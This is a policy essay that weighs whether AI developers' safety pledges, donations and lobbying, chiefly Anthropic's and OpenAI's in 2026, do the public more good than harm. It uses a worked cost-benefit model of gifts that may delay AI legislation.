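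### Safety promises under competition

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety rules. It withdrew its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy is therefore weakest when competition is closest, which is when companies are most tempted to neglect safety.

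In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It dissolved the team less than a year later. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said as he left that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

More recently, both companies have slowed down at some disadvantage to themselves. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security. It describes the competitive disadvantage as real, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Anthropic moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. The Greek outlet InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην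 εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds that dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work and more than 100 others will join them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

These delays are better evidence of concern about safety than a donation is, because a company that delays lets its rivals catch up. Both companies had weakened earlier commitments before the delays, so their written promises have been a poor guide to what they later did. There are too few cases to predict whether either company will next do more or less than it promised.

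Anthropic's plans give a rough idea of how competition affects caution. It intends to try waiting 14 days after it finishes training an advanced model before using that model in research on the next one. Amodei wants a law that would make every developer wait 60 to 90 days. If he thinks 60 days is right, the 46-day difference is caution that Anthropic would like the whole industry to adopt but will not adopt alone, though a trial period may simply be a sensible way to begin.

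Gifts of money could prove more durable than promises about AI development, because giving away shares makes a company's owners poorer without causing its engineers to fall behind competitors. The weakness is that Anthropic pledged a percentage rather than a fixed sum, so the value of the gift depends on the share price.

### What the companies asked Congress for

Anthropic asked for binding rules before it announced its fund. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing of models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He compared this to the safety checks on aircraft and wanted a government agency to be able to block or withdraw a dangerous model. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reported that Anthropic's framework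 paired those duties with public investment in society's ability to withstand attacks. At that point, at least, Anthropic presented resilience as an addition to regulation rather than a replacement for it.

The companies' attitude to state laws is another test, because a weak national law could do more harm than none if it cancelled stronger state laws. In early June, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte proposed a draft bill that would pre-empt state laws for three years. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, has criticised a three-year clause in the proposed Frontier AI Act in similar terms. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at a December panel that Keith covered.

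Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade association, told the same panel that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most and may drive some services out of a state. That is a fair concern about details such as definitions and age checks, but it doesn't require a weak national standard. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says Congress should override state law only if the federal law is at least as strong as the company's own framework, and even then only on the safety functions the federal law covers. The company had also supported several state laws that require developers to publish their safety practices.

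On 30 November 2026 Amodei and OpenAI's leaders published new proposals within hours of each other. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a federal law. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, proposed limits on how capable AI should become relative to people. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported the two essays together as calls to rein in AI, but they differ on who would do the reining in:

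| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | Congress, with states free to go further | AI developers, by agreement |
| Who checks | Government agencies or testers they license, plus outside evaluators inside each company | Not specified |
| When development must wait | When a model's abilities pass set limits without matching safeguards | When a developer can't show sufficient safeguards for the next threshold |
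| What happens to a company that breaks the rules | The government can block training or use of the model | Not specified |

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, a Spanish-language comparison, reaches much the same conclusion, that the law decides in one proposal and the developers decide in the other. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education technology, was more blunt in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), calling OpenAI's essay a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

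That is a little harsh, because OpenAI did commit itself to something. It proposed measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next word in a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of words and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives them one in two has a perplexity of 2, so a lower score is better. OpenAI promised to publish its scores although rivals could learn from them.

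The measure has serious weaknesses as a basis for limits. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that it is hard to compare between developers and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could become much more capable without crossing a perplexity threshold. Diario TI adds that OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't check them. Amodei nonetheless welcomed the measure as a step towards a common yardstick, which suggests that a legislature could use some version of it if an independent body took the measurements.

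One essay is also too little evidence to classify OpenAI as an opponent of regulation. In September, Reuters had reported that the company was calling for mandatory national safety rules. OpenAI's reason for wanting shared standards is a good argument for a law too. The company complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival developers follow comparable standards, and it still would not know under an agreement with no inspector.

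On the public record, Anthropic made gifts and supported binding rules, some of them stricter than its own practice. OpenAI also made gifts, and it supported binding rules in September and an agreement among companies in November, but it has been much less specific than Anthropic about what a law should contain.

### Political money and the White House accord

Brockman gave $25 million of his own money to Leading the Future, a political group that backs candidates who oppose strict state rules on AI. His donation may not reflect OpenAI's policy, since the company's leaders don't agree about everything. Altman said in a New York Times interview in November that he and Brockman both thought handing control to AI would be a terrible idea but differed on the risks and safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

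However, Brockman is hardly a private citizen here. He signed OpenAI's essay, and any legislator who meets him probably knows about the donation. The donation is weak evidence of what OpenAI wants, but it could still undermine the rules that OpenAI says it supports.

Anthropic itself gave the $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, so the donation is much better evidence of Anthropic's position than Brockman's is of OpenAI's. But Anthropic is also buying political influence with corporate money. People who would object to a company spending $40 million against safeguards should be at least a little uneasy about this, because a good cause doesn't make the practice healthier.

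On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. InfoCom reports that Amodei welcomed it but argued that one company breaking its voluntary commitments could be enough to endanger the public.

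Six of the biggest names in AI back the accord, so it is closer than either company's fund to the industry-wide pledges that most reduced demand for regulation in experiments by Malhotra and colleagues. But Trump would probably have resisted a demanding law even without the accord, since he has warned that strict regulation could slow American progress and has cited the danger that China would catch up.

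The accord is more likely to have an effect in Congress. The Business Times reported that sweeping Democratic midterm victories and growing public concern had made safety legislation more likely. Members close to supporting a bill could now cite the accord as a reason to wait. They could also use it as a draft for legislation, since six companies have publicly accepted auditors and would find it awkward to call auditing unworkable.

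Signing the accord doesn't show much about the other four signatories, because a company might sign either to prepare for a law it expects or in the hope of avoiding one. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), from Common Dreams, a progressive news site critical of the industry, found Amodei's proposal more detailed and more explicit about limits than those from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. So, by the standard applied to OpenAI and Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed a voluntary accord and offered less on binding rules than Anthropic has.

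### Image before a share sale

Anthropic announced its fund on 18 October, about a month before its shares began trading. By July, it had posted a notice on its website that it had confidentially given regulators a draft registration for a share sale. It therefore knew that it would soon need the goodwill of investors and officials. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, discussed the pledge alongside the coming sale and increasingly negative public reactions to AI.

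If the fund eventually gave away all its shares, the other shareholders would be left with 95% of the company, so goodwill would need to raise the company's value by a little over 5% for them to break even (1 ÷ 0.95 = 1.053). That is a lot to expect from one announcement. But because Anthropic still owns the fund, shareholders benefit now from any goodwill and bear the cost only as the fund spends, which would suit a company that cared only about its image.

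Anthropic gives a different reason, that AI may disrupt work faster than research grants can help. The two explanations are compatible, and the timing fits both, because a company about to go public can most easily reserve shares for the public before outside investors buy in and object.

Amodei did not soften his demands in his essay of 30 November, published about two weeks after the share sale, when the most obvious need for good publicity had passed. This is some evidence against the theory that Anthropic talked about regulation to help the sale, but two weeks is a short time and the company still has to please customers, recruits and a new Congress.

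### A moat against rivals

Other critics think Anthropic wants regulation because it would protect the company from competitors. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece on a conservative website, argues that Amodei's rules would depend on a web of institutions tied to Anthropic by money and personal connections. Under Amodei's proposal, government agencies would test models or license others to do it, so the state would choose the testers. The complaint still has some force, because experienced testers are scarce and some of them depend on grantmakers that Anthropic's executives favour. An agency in a hurry might license existing testers.

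The cost of complying could also protect large companies from competition. Suppose, with invented figures, that the required assessments cost $50 million a year. A developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while one with $200 million would spend 25%. Anthropic's June framework confined its obligations to developers of the most capable models, which spares most small companies, but the burden would still fall on a firm just as it was becoming a serious competitor.

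Parts of Amodei's plan don't fit the theory that AI companies seek regulation to keep out competitors. Under his proposal, companies would stay liable for the harm they cause even if they followed all the new rules. A company that wanted a law mainly for protection would presumably ask that compliance shield it from lawsuits. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, which most companies find inconvenient. The plan's compulsory wait before a new model can help build its successor would slow the leading developer at least as much as the ones behind it.

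His proposals on China fit the theory much better. He wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off China's remote access to data centres, and act against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a rival's outputs. He argues that a larger American lead would give companies room to be careful. That may be right, but these measures would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors while doing Anthropic little harm.

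The export controls are also the proposals closest to becoming law. In early December legislators were negotiating over whether to add three export-control bills that Amodei supports to a defence bill that must pass before the end of 2026. He still called his principles for testing and limiting American developers an early outline. If Congress passes the export controls and drops the rest, Anthropic will have gained a commercial advantage from its campaign, whatever Amodei hoped for. It would then be fair to judge the company by how hard it kept pushing for the rules that bind Anthropic itself.

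*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), published in the conservative National Review, said that Amodei's proposals had been received coldly outside Anthropic. In *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, the blogger saanyaojha grants that Anthropic benefits from the way it wants people to think about AI, but still believes that Amodei is earnest.

Some critics complain instead that both companies want too little regulation. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, meaning systems that exceed human abilities. "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," Casar wrote after Amodei's essay appeared. Amodei thinks that stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might develop the technology first and the public would lose great benefits. OpenAI says it would rather never build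 superintelligence than surrender human control, but it isn't asking for a ban. Both positions match the pattern in other industries, where companies that adopt voluntary measures support rules fairly close to their own practice and resist those that would end the business. Amodei and Altman would lose money from a ban, but they could still be right about it.

### Reputation as a way to move rivals

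Amodei responds to the general suspicion of reputational motives by saying that he uses reputation deliberately, in a strategy he calls a "Race to the Top". Many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, other companies become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. If he is right, a developer's wish to look responsible can improve safety at companies that never gave a grant.

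The account comes from the person with the most to gain from it, and he offers no figures. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi likes the mechanism and thinks its effects are usually good, but he sees a way it could mislead. Candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices, so rivals may overestimate how much recruits care about them.

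His larger objection is that Anthropic's idea of the top is still woefully inadequate. Amodei admits that the strategy works better for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. If the practices that spread are too weak for the systems that arrive sooner, the public could end up less safe even though companies behave more responsibly. Testing this would require listing the practices that rivals copied from Anthropic, with dates, and comparing them with how much faster rivals moved because Anthropic was ahead. The copied practices would be fairly easy to trace from company documents, but the extra speed would be much harder to measure.

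## When a self-interested contribution does more good than harm

### The calculation

A gift can protect people and still cost them something by postponing a law. Valuing both effects in dollars makes them comparable:

net value = (a × q × B) − (D × Y)

B is the benefit to the public if the gift pays only for work that would not otherwise happen and the recipients spend it well, minus the benefit the money would otherwise have produced. If a $100 million project produces $600 million in benefits, and the company would otherwise have paid the $100 million to its shareholders, B is $500 million.

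Additionality, a, and the quality of the spending, q, both range from 0 to 1. Quality is the good the money does divided by the good it would have done in the best available project. If that project is outbreak detection, a literacy campaign that does a fifth as much good per dollar has a quality of 0.2.

D is the expected delay, in years, that the gift causes to a public measure. A one-in-ten chance of a year's delay counts as 0.1 years. D also covers laws that never pass. If a gift takes one percentage point off the chance of a law that would have lasted ten years, the public loses a tenth of a year of that law on average. Y is the measure's yearly value minus its costs.

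Suppose, with invented figures, that a $100 million gift would produce $500 million in benefits if it were wholly additional and well spent, but that it also delays a law worth $2 billion a year. Each day of delay costs about $5.5 million, so the gift does more good than harm only if the delay is shorter than about 91 days. With additionality of 0.6 and quality of 0.7, the gift produces $210 million and the limit falls to about 38 days. With additionality of 0.3 and quality of 0.5, it produces $75 million and the limit is about 14 days. The lower figure for additionality is realistic, since raters judged that England's Responsibility Deal had probably brought about only 26% of the actions that food companies planned under it.

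The result depends heavily on the political situation. The gift is the same in every row of the table and yields $210 million. In the second and third rows, it also delays by a year any law that would otherwise have passed.

| Situation | Expected effect on the law | Value of that effect | Net value of the gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law in prospect | None | 0 | +$210 million |
| 10% chance of a law | 36.5 days later | −$200 million | +$10 million |
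| 50% chance of a law | Half a year later | −$1 billion | −$790 million |
| The gift helps a law to pass | 30 days sooner | +$164 million | +$374 million |

A year is a long delay for one gift to cause, and the true delay could be much shorter. The outcome in the last row is possible if, for example, the gift pays to train testers whom a regulator then hires.

The benefit of a gift grows with the money, but the delay it causes probably depends more on how many voters and legislators hear about it. A $10 million gift of the same kind yields $21 million in benefits, and if it got as much publicity as the larger one, a four-day delay would cancel those benefits. The public should therefore prefer large gifts that get little publicity over small gifts that get a lot. A donor that wants a good reputation cheaply prefers the opposite, which is one way the reputation motive does lower the value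 of a gift.

### Conditions that make a gift worth having

If the work would have happened anyway, funding it does no direct good, though it can still delay a law. Even research done purely for safety can produce results that were coming anyway. Ren and colleagues point out that some safety problems shrink as developers build larger models with more computing power, while others get worse, so they advise researchers to concentrate on problems that greater scale won't solve.

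The work should also complement rules instead of replacing them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats AI as safe while a developer's systems stay within the range of capabilities that people know how to handle. Evaluators can warn that a developer is about to leave that range, but the warning protects nobody unless somebody holds the developer back. Suppose a testing programme is worth $500 million with a rule that can stop a dangerous release, and $100 million without one. At the same additionality and quality as before, a gift to that programme yields $210 million with the rule and $42 million without it, so a donor that pays for testing but blocks the rule destroys most of the value of its own gift.

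The donor should not be able to steer the money or withdraw it. Steering lowers the quality of the work, as Philip Morris's campaign against teenage smoking showed, and a donor that can withdraw can stop paying once a law is no longer likely. The Gambling Commission noted that under Britain's voluntary system gambling companies could pick projects, withdraw funding or change the amounts at any time, which made them appear to control the system. In June 2020, for instance, the industry's trade body announced that £100 million promised to the Chadlington Committee would go instead to GambleAware, a charity that distributed the industry's donations. But a donor that can't withdraw can't stop a recipient from wasting the money, so somebody else, such as an independent board or a public agency, needs that power.

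Recipients need to stay free to criticise the donor, because their silence can delay laws that their criticism would help to pass. The essay *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* compares AI safety groups that depend on wealth from Anthropic to a drug-evaluation institute funded by a drug company. It concludes that the groups could lose the ability to say that Anthropic needs constraining, even while Anthropic behaves well. Recipients therefore need enough other income to survive if the donor leaves, as well as a clause guaranteeing free speech.

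Finally, the donor should not oppose a stronger public measure. This matters less for the work itself than for how legislators see the gift. If the donor is asking for a law, legislators can hardly cite the donor's generosity as a reason not to pass one. The condition only makes sense for worthwhile measures, since a company may oppose a law because it is bad.

When a good bill is close to passing, the donor's politics and the recipients' freedom matter most. Raising the quality of the example gift from 0.7 to 0.9 adds $60 million in value, but delaying the bill by 11 days would cancel that gain. When no bill is in prospect, there is little to delay, and most of the gift's value depends on whether the work would not have happened otherwise and who controls the money. All four factors matter in Washington, where legislators are debating a federal AI law.

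Anthropic's fund does better when judged by its donor's politics than by who controls it, because Anthropic supports binding rules but owns the fund. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that other nonprofits and foundations worry about the OpenAI Foundation's independence from OpenAI.

### Protection that cannot wait for a law

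Sometimes people need protection before any law could take effect. Suppose a new AI model lets criminals find flaws in hospital software this year, but a law requiring hospitals to fix them would take two years. A gift that pays for immediate repairs would prevent attacks that the law would be too late to stop.

Urgency raises the value of the gift, because the government is unlikely to do the work in time, but delaying the law would still do harm. If the gift postponed the law by 30 days, the public would gain $210 million from the gift and lose $164 million from the delay. It would be $46 million better off, so the gift would be worth accepting. The loss might also be smaller, because the repairs would already have fixed some of the problems the law is meant to fix.

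A company's claim that a gift is urgent is easy to check, because the protection it funds must start before a law could provide it. Open-ended pledges like those of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic don't meet this test as a whole, although individual grants might. A donor that is filling a gap should also be willing to set an end date, or to let a public agency take over the work once the law is in force.

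### A gift inside a lobbying campaign

Some gifts do good in themselves and also help the donor lobby. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) studied this in American federal rulemaking from 2003 to 2016. When an agency proposes a rule, companies and nonprofits send in comments, and officials compare them to separate useful information from biased information. That works badly if a company has funded some of the nonprofits without the officials knowing. Such grants are legal, tax-exempt and hard to trace.

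According to Chicago Booth, a nonprofit that had recently received at least $5,000 from a company's foundation was 76% more likely to comment on a rule that the company had also commented on, even after the researchers accounted for companies' tendency to fund groups with similar interests. The nonprofits' comments also tended to resemble their donors'. Bertrand and colleagues found that when a company's recent grantees had commented, the agency's discussion of its final rule more closely resembled the company's own comments. This suggests that officials were listening, though it doesn't show how much the rule itself changed.

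In an article for ProMarket, the researchers note that a homeless shelter supported the merger of AT&T and T-Mobile just after receiving a grant from AT&T's foundation, and that Save the Children dropped its campaign for a soda tax around the time it received $5 million from PepsiCo in 2009. The timing looks bad, but it doesn't prove that the money was the reason for either decision.

Most corporate giving is probably not politically motivated. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) studied foundations linked to large American companies and estimated that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be. That was still 2.5 times what political action committees, the usual channel for companies' campaign donations, gave each year. The share may well be higher for AI developers, since Congress is considering laws that would affect their whole business.

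Suppose a developer's lobbying alone would delay the law in the example by 60 days, and lobbying together with a well-publicised gift would delay it by 90. The gift yields $210 million and the extra 30 days of delay cost $164 million, so the gift leaves the public $46 million better off. The full 90 days cost $493 million, so the gift and lobbying together leave the public $283 million worse off. A charity deciding whether to accept the gift should use the $46 million figure, because refusing the gift wouldn't stop the lobbying. A legislator deciding whether the company deserves any credit should use the $283 million figure.

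If nonprofits had to name recent corporate donors when they commented on a rule, officials could discount comments from corporate-funded groups, and the public would still benefit from their good work.

### Safety methods that only careful companies adopt

Some people who work on AI safety argue that safety research without regulation can backfire because careful developers adopt each new safeguard and slow down, while reckless ones ignore it and take the lead. If that is right, a gift that produces a better safeguard could leave less careful developers with the most capable AI.

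Some evidence suggests that competition makes developers less careful. In the laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were losing a race were more likely to choose the unsafe way of catching up. The game was highly simplified, and its players were not running companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. It found little evidence on whether leading developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long term.

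Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three developers that each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A developer that gets ahead has a better chance of a large commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of them would destroy what all three have at stake. Each developer therefore gets the full benefit of moving faster but bears only part of the risk. Gan compared their behaviour with a common rule that sets the same share of computing power for all three.

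| What the three developers do | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All race, with half their computing power on research and 5% on safety | 75% |
| One cuts its research to the level of the common rule | 57% |
| All put 25% into safety but keep racing | 54% |
| All follow the common rule, with 5% on safety | 6% |
| All follow the common rule, with 25% on safety | 4% |

When one developer holds back, its rivals slow down too, from 50% of their computing power to 35%. Its restraint achieves 27% of the risk reduction that the common rule would, so the model doesn't support the claim that one company's caution makes everybody less safe.

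Better safety research also lowers the risk in Gan's model, but by less than it would if developers didn't respond by racing faster. If each month of safety work produced a quarter more knowledge, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged speed, but only to 66% once developers sped up. Across the improvements Gan tried, the extra racing cancelled between 26% and 34% of the gain.

These percentages are illustrative, and Gan says they don't estimate the actual risk. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model assumes that developers never change their research share during the race. With a starting risk of 25%, the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

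In another model, by Robert Trager and four colleagues, competition can erase the benefit of a safety breakthrough. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains that a cheaper safety method lets companies build a more capable system at the same level of risk, and they use it to outdo their rivals instead of becoming safer. But a company that is already building the most capable system it can can't easily turn extra safety into extra performance, so its safety improves. Small breakthroughs may therefore help most when companies are reckless and least when they are already fairly careful. A breakthrough can even raise the total risk in this model, but only under assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers highly unlikely to hold in practice.

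Competition can sometimes increase spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider selling to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot. A chatbot that gives customers bad legal advice hurts the agency's reputation, and competition generally makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may spend too little because it doesn't receive the full benefit of its safety work. A legal minimum raises safety spending in the model, but a strict one lowers profits and might drive the provider out of the market. The model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes, which is probably why it is much more favourable to competition than Gan's.

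A gift for safety methods therefore usually does some good without a common rule and much more with one. As a rough guess, if the 27% from Gan's model carried over to the example, a gift yielding $210 million under a common rule would yield $57 million without one, and would then break even at about ten days' delay. The best methods to fund are expensive to invent but cheap to use, because rivals have little reason to reject them. Most companies will adopt methods that slow them down only if a rule requires it.

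### What a recipient should do

Recipients have different information and powers from lawmakers. In March 2024 the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, published advice on awkward donations. According to *New guidance for charities facing decisions about donations* (2024), trustees should start from the position of accepting a donation, then weigh the risks of refusing it, such as lost services, against the risks of accepting it, such as lost supporters. They can negotiate the terms or explain their decision publicly, but should not base it on personal views unrelated to the charity's purposes.

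This is sensible advice for protecting a charity, but it covers only the charity's own interests, and a delayed law harms the public. A hospital charity that followed the guidance carefully could still accept money that postponed a law worth far more than the gift, unless its trustees counted better laws among its purposes.

British gambling clinics and charities have handled industry money differently. Lottery Daily's *GambleAware CEO demands levy for ‘whole system approach’ to RET funding* (2022) cites reports from early 2022 that the NHS would stop taking donations from gambling-linked charities to protect the integrity of its clinics. GambleAware kept taking the industry's money while campaigning to replace it. In April 2021 it had recommended a compulsory levy of 1% of operators' gross gambling yield, according to SBC News' *Zoe Osmond mandatory levy needed to bring full transparency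 to RET funding* (2022). Donations were growing at the time, and Focus Gaming News' *UK gambling charity calls for mandatory levy to fund treatment* puts them at £15.6 million in twelve months, up £4.5 million, but the charity complained that it couldn't plan around income that changed from year to year.

GambleAware got most of what it asked for. The UK government declared the voluntary system "no longer fit for purpose" and introduced a levy. Nobody can say how much GambleAware's campaign contributed. But taking the industry's donations evidently didn't stop it from campaigning, and ministers couldn't easily claim that donations were enough when the main recipient disagreed. GambleAware also had an interest in the outcome. In its response to the government's consultation, it welcomed the levy and asked that charities like itself keep a role in the new system.

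The NHS could afford to refuse because it had taxpayers' money. A small charity without other income would have had to close services. Suppose that accepting the example gift delays the law by 30 days, that the recipient's campaigning brings the law forward by 10 days, and that nobody else takes the money if this recipient refuses.

| Recipient's choice | Value of the work | Effect on the law | Net value |
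|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse and say nothing | 0 | None | 0 |
| Refuse and campaign | 0 | 10 days sooner | +$55 million |
| Accept and say nothing | $210 million | 30 days later | +$46 million |
| Accept and campaign | $210 million | 20 days later | +$100 million |

On these figures, accepting quietly is slightly worse than refusing and campaigning. Accepting while campaigning is best, but only if the donor cannot withdraw. If the donor stopped paying halfway because the campaign annoyed it, the work would be worth $105 million, the delay would still cost $110 million, and the public would be a little worse off than if the charity had silently refused. A recipient that plans to campaign should therefore ask for the whole sum at the start. Refusing is better when accepting would delay the law by more than 38 days, or when the money would make the recipient stop campaigning.

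The OpenAI Foundation offered $17.2 million to SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models and also runs an early-warning system for disease outbreaks. SecureBio accepted the money for the warning system only and keeps it in a separate account. Its two divisions have separate leaders, and the testers published criticisms of an OpenAI model's safeguards while the foundation was still deciding on the grant. That is encouraging, although this account comes from SecureBio itself. OpenAI also paid SecureBio to test the model, which ties the testers to the company more closely than the grant does.

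An estimate from inside SecureBio suggests that refusing only OpenAI-linked money would have delayed its work by about six months. Refusing all money linked to AI companies, including their employees' donations, would have made the work extremely hard to fund. How much a grant adds therefore depends on which donors the recipient would refuse. If other funders would have stepped in after six months, the grant brought warning six months earlier and freed those funders' money for something else.

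### If someone else would take the money

People who accept money from a company seeking publicity often say that somebody else would take it if they refused. If that is true, refusing won't deprive the company of its publicity, but the work would also get done without them. The choice then depends on how they differ from the next recipient.

Suppose the next recipient would spend the example gift with a quality of 0.5 instead of 0.7. Accepting the gift then adds $60 million of benefit, which 11 extra days of delay would cancel. A famous charity could cause that much delay more easily than an obscure one, because legislators would take its name as an endorsement. The argument is therefore most convincing from a little-known group with rare skills, and least convincing from a famous one doing work that many others could do.

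If one group refuses funding, another will not always do the work instead. Few organisations can run an early-warning system for engineered diseases, and if they all refused, the work might stop. Groups in small fields may overlook that they could agree to accept money only on certain terms, such as full payment in advance and a right to publish. A donor could not then avoid one group's terms by going to another.

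### When the numbers cannot decide

The example gift does more good than harm only if it delays the law by less than 38 days. Nobody could detect a delay that short in a law that takes years to pass, and the histories of alcohol and gambling policy don't show whether voluntary schemes caused any delay at all.

The yearly value of an AI law is even less certain. If it were $200 million instead of $2 billion, the gift would break even at a delay of more than a year, and if it were $20 billion, at less than four days. Informed people disagree by at least this much because they disagree about the danger. Gan's main case starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe, while the surveys of AI researchers he cites give medians of 5% to 10%. Delaying a badly designed law could even be a benefit, if the law cost more than it prevented or shut out careful newcomers.

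The calculation is still useful in clear cases. A gift that funds additional work in a country with no AI bill is almost certainly worth accepting, whatever the donor wants from it. A gift from a company fighting a good bill that is a few votes short of passing probably isn't worth accepting quietly. In cases between these, a recipient can't work out whether to accept, but it can still negotiate. For anyone who thinks the law is worth having, getting the money in advance and staying free to criticise the donor improve the result, however long the law is delayed.
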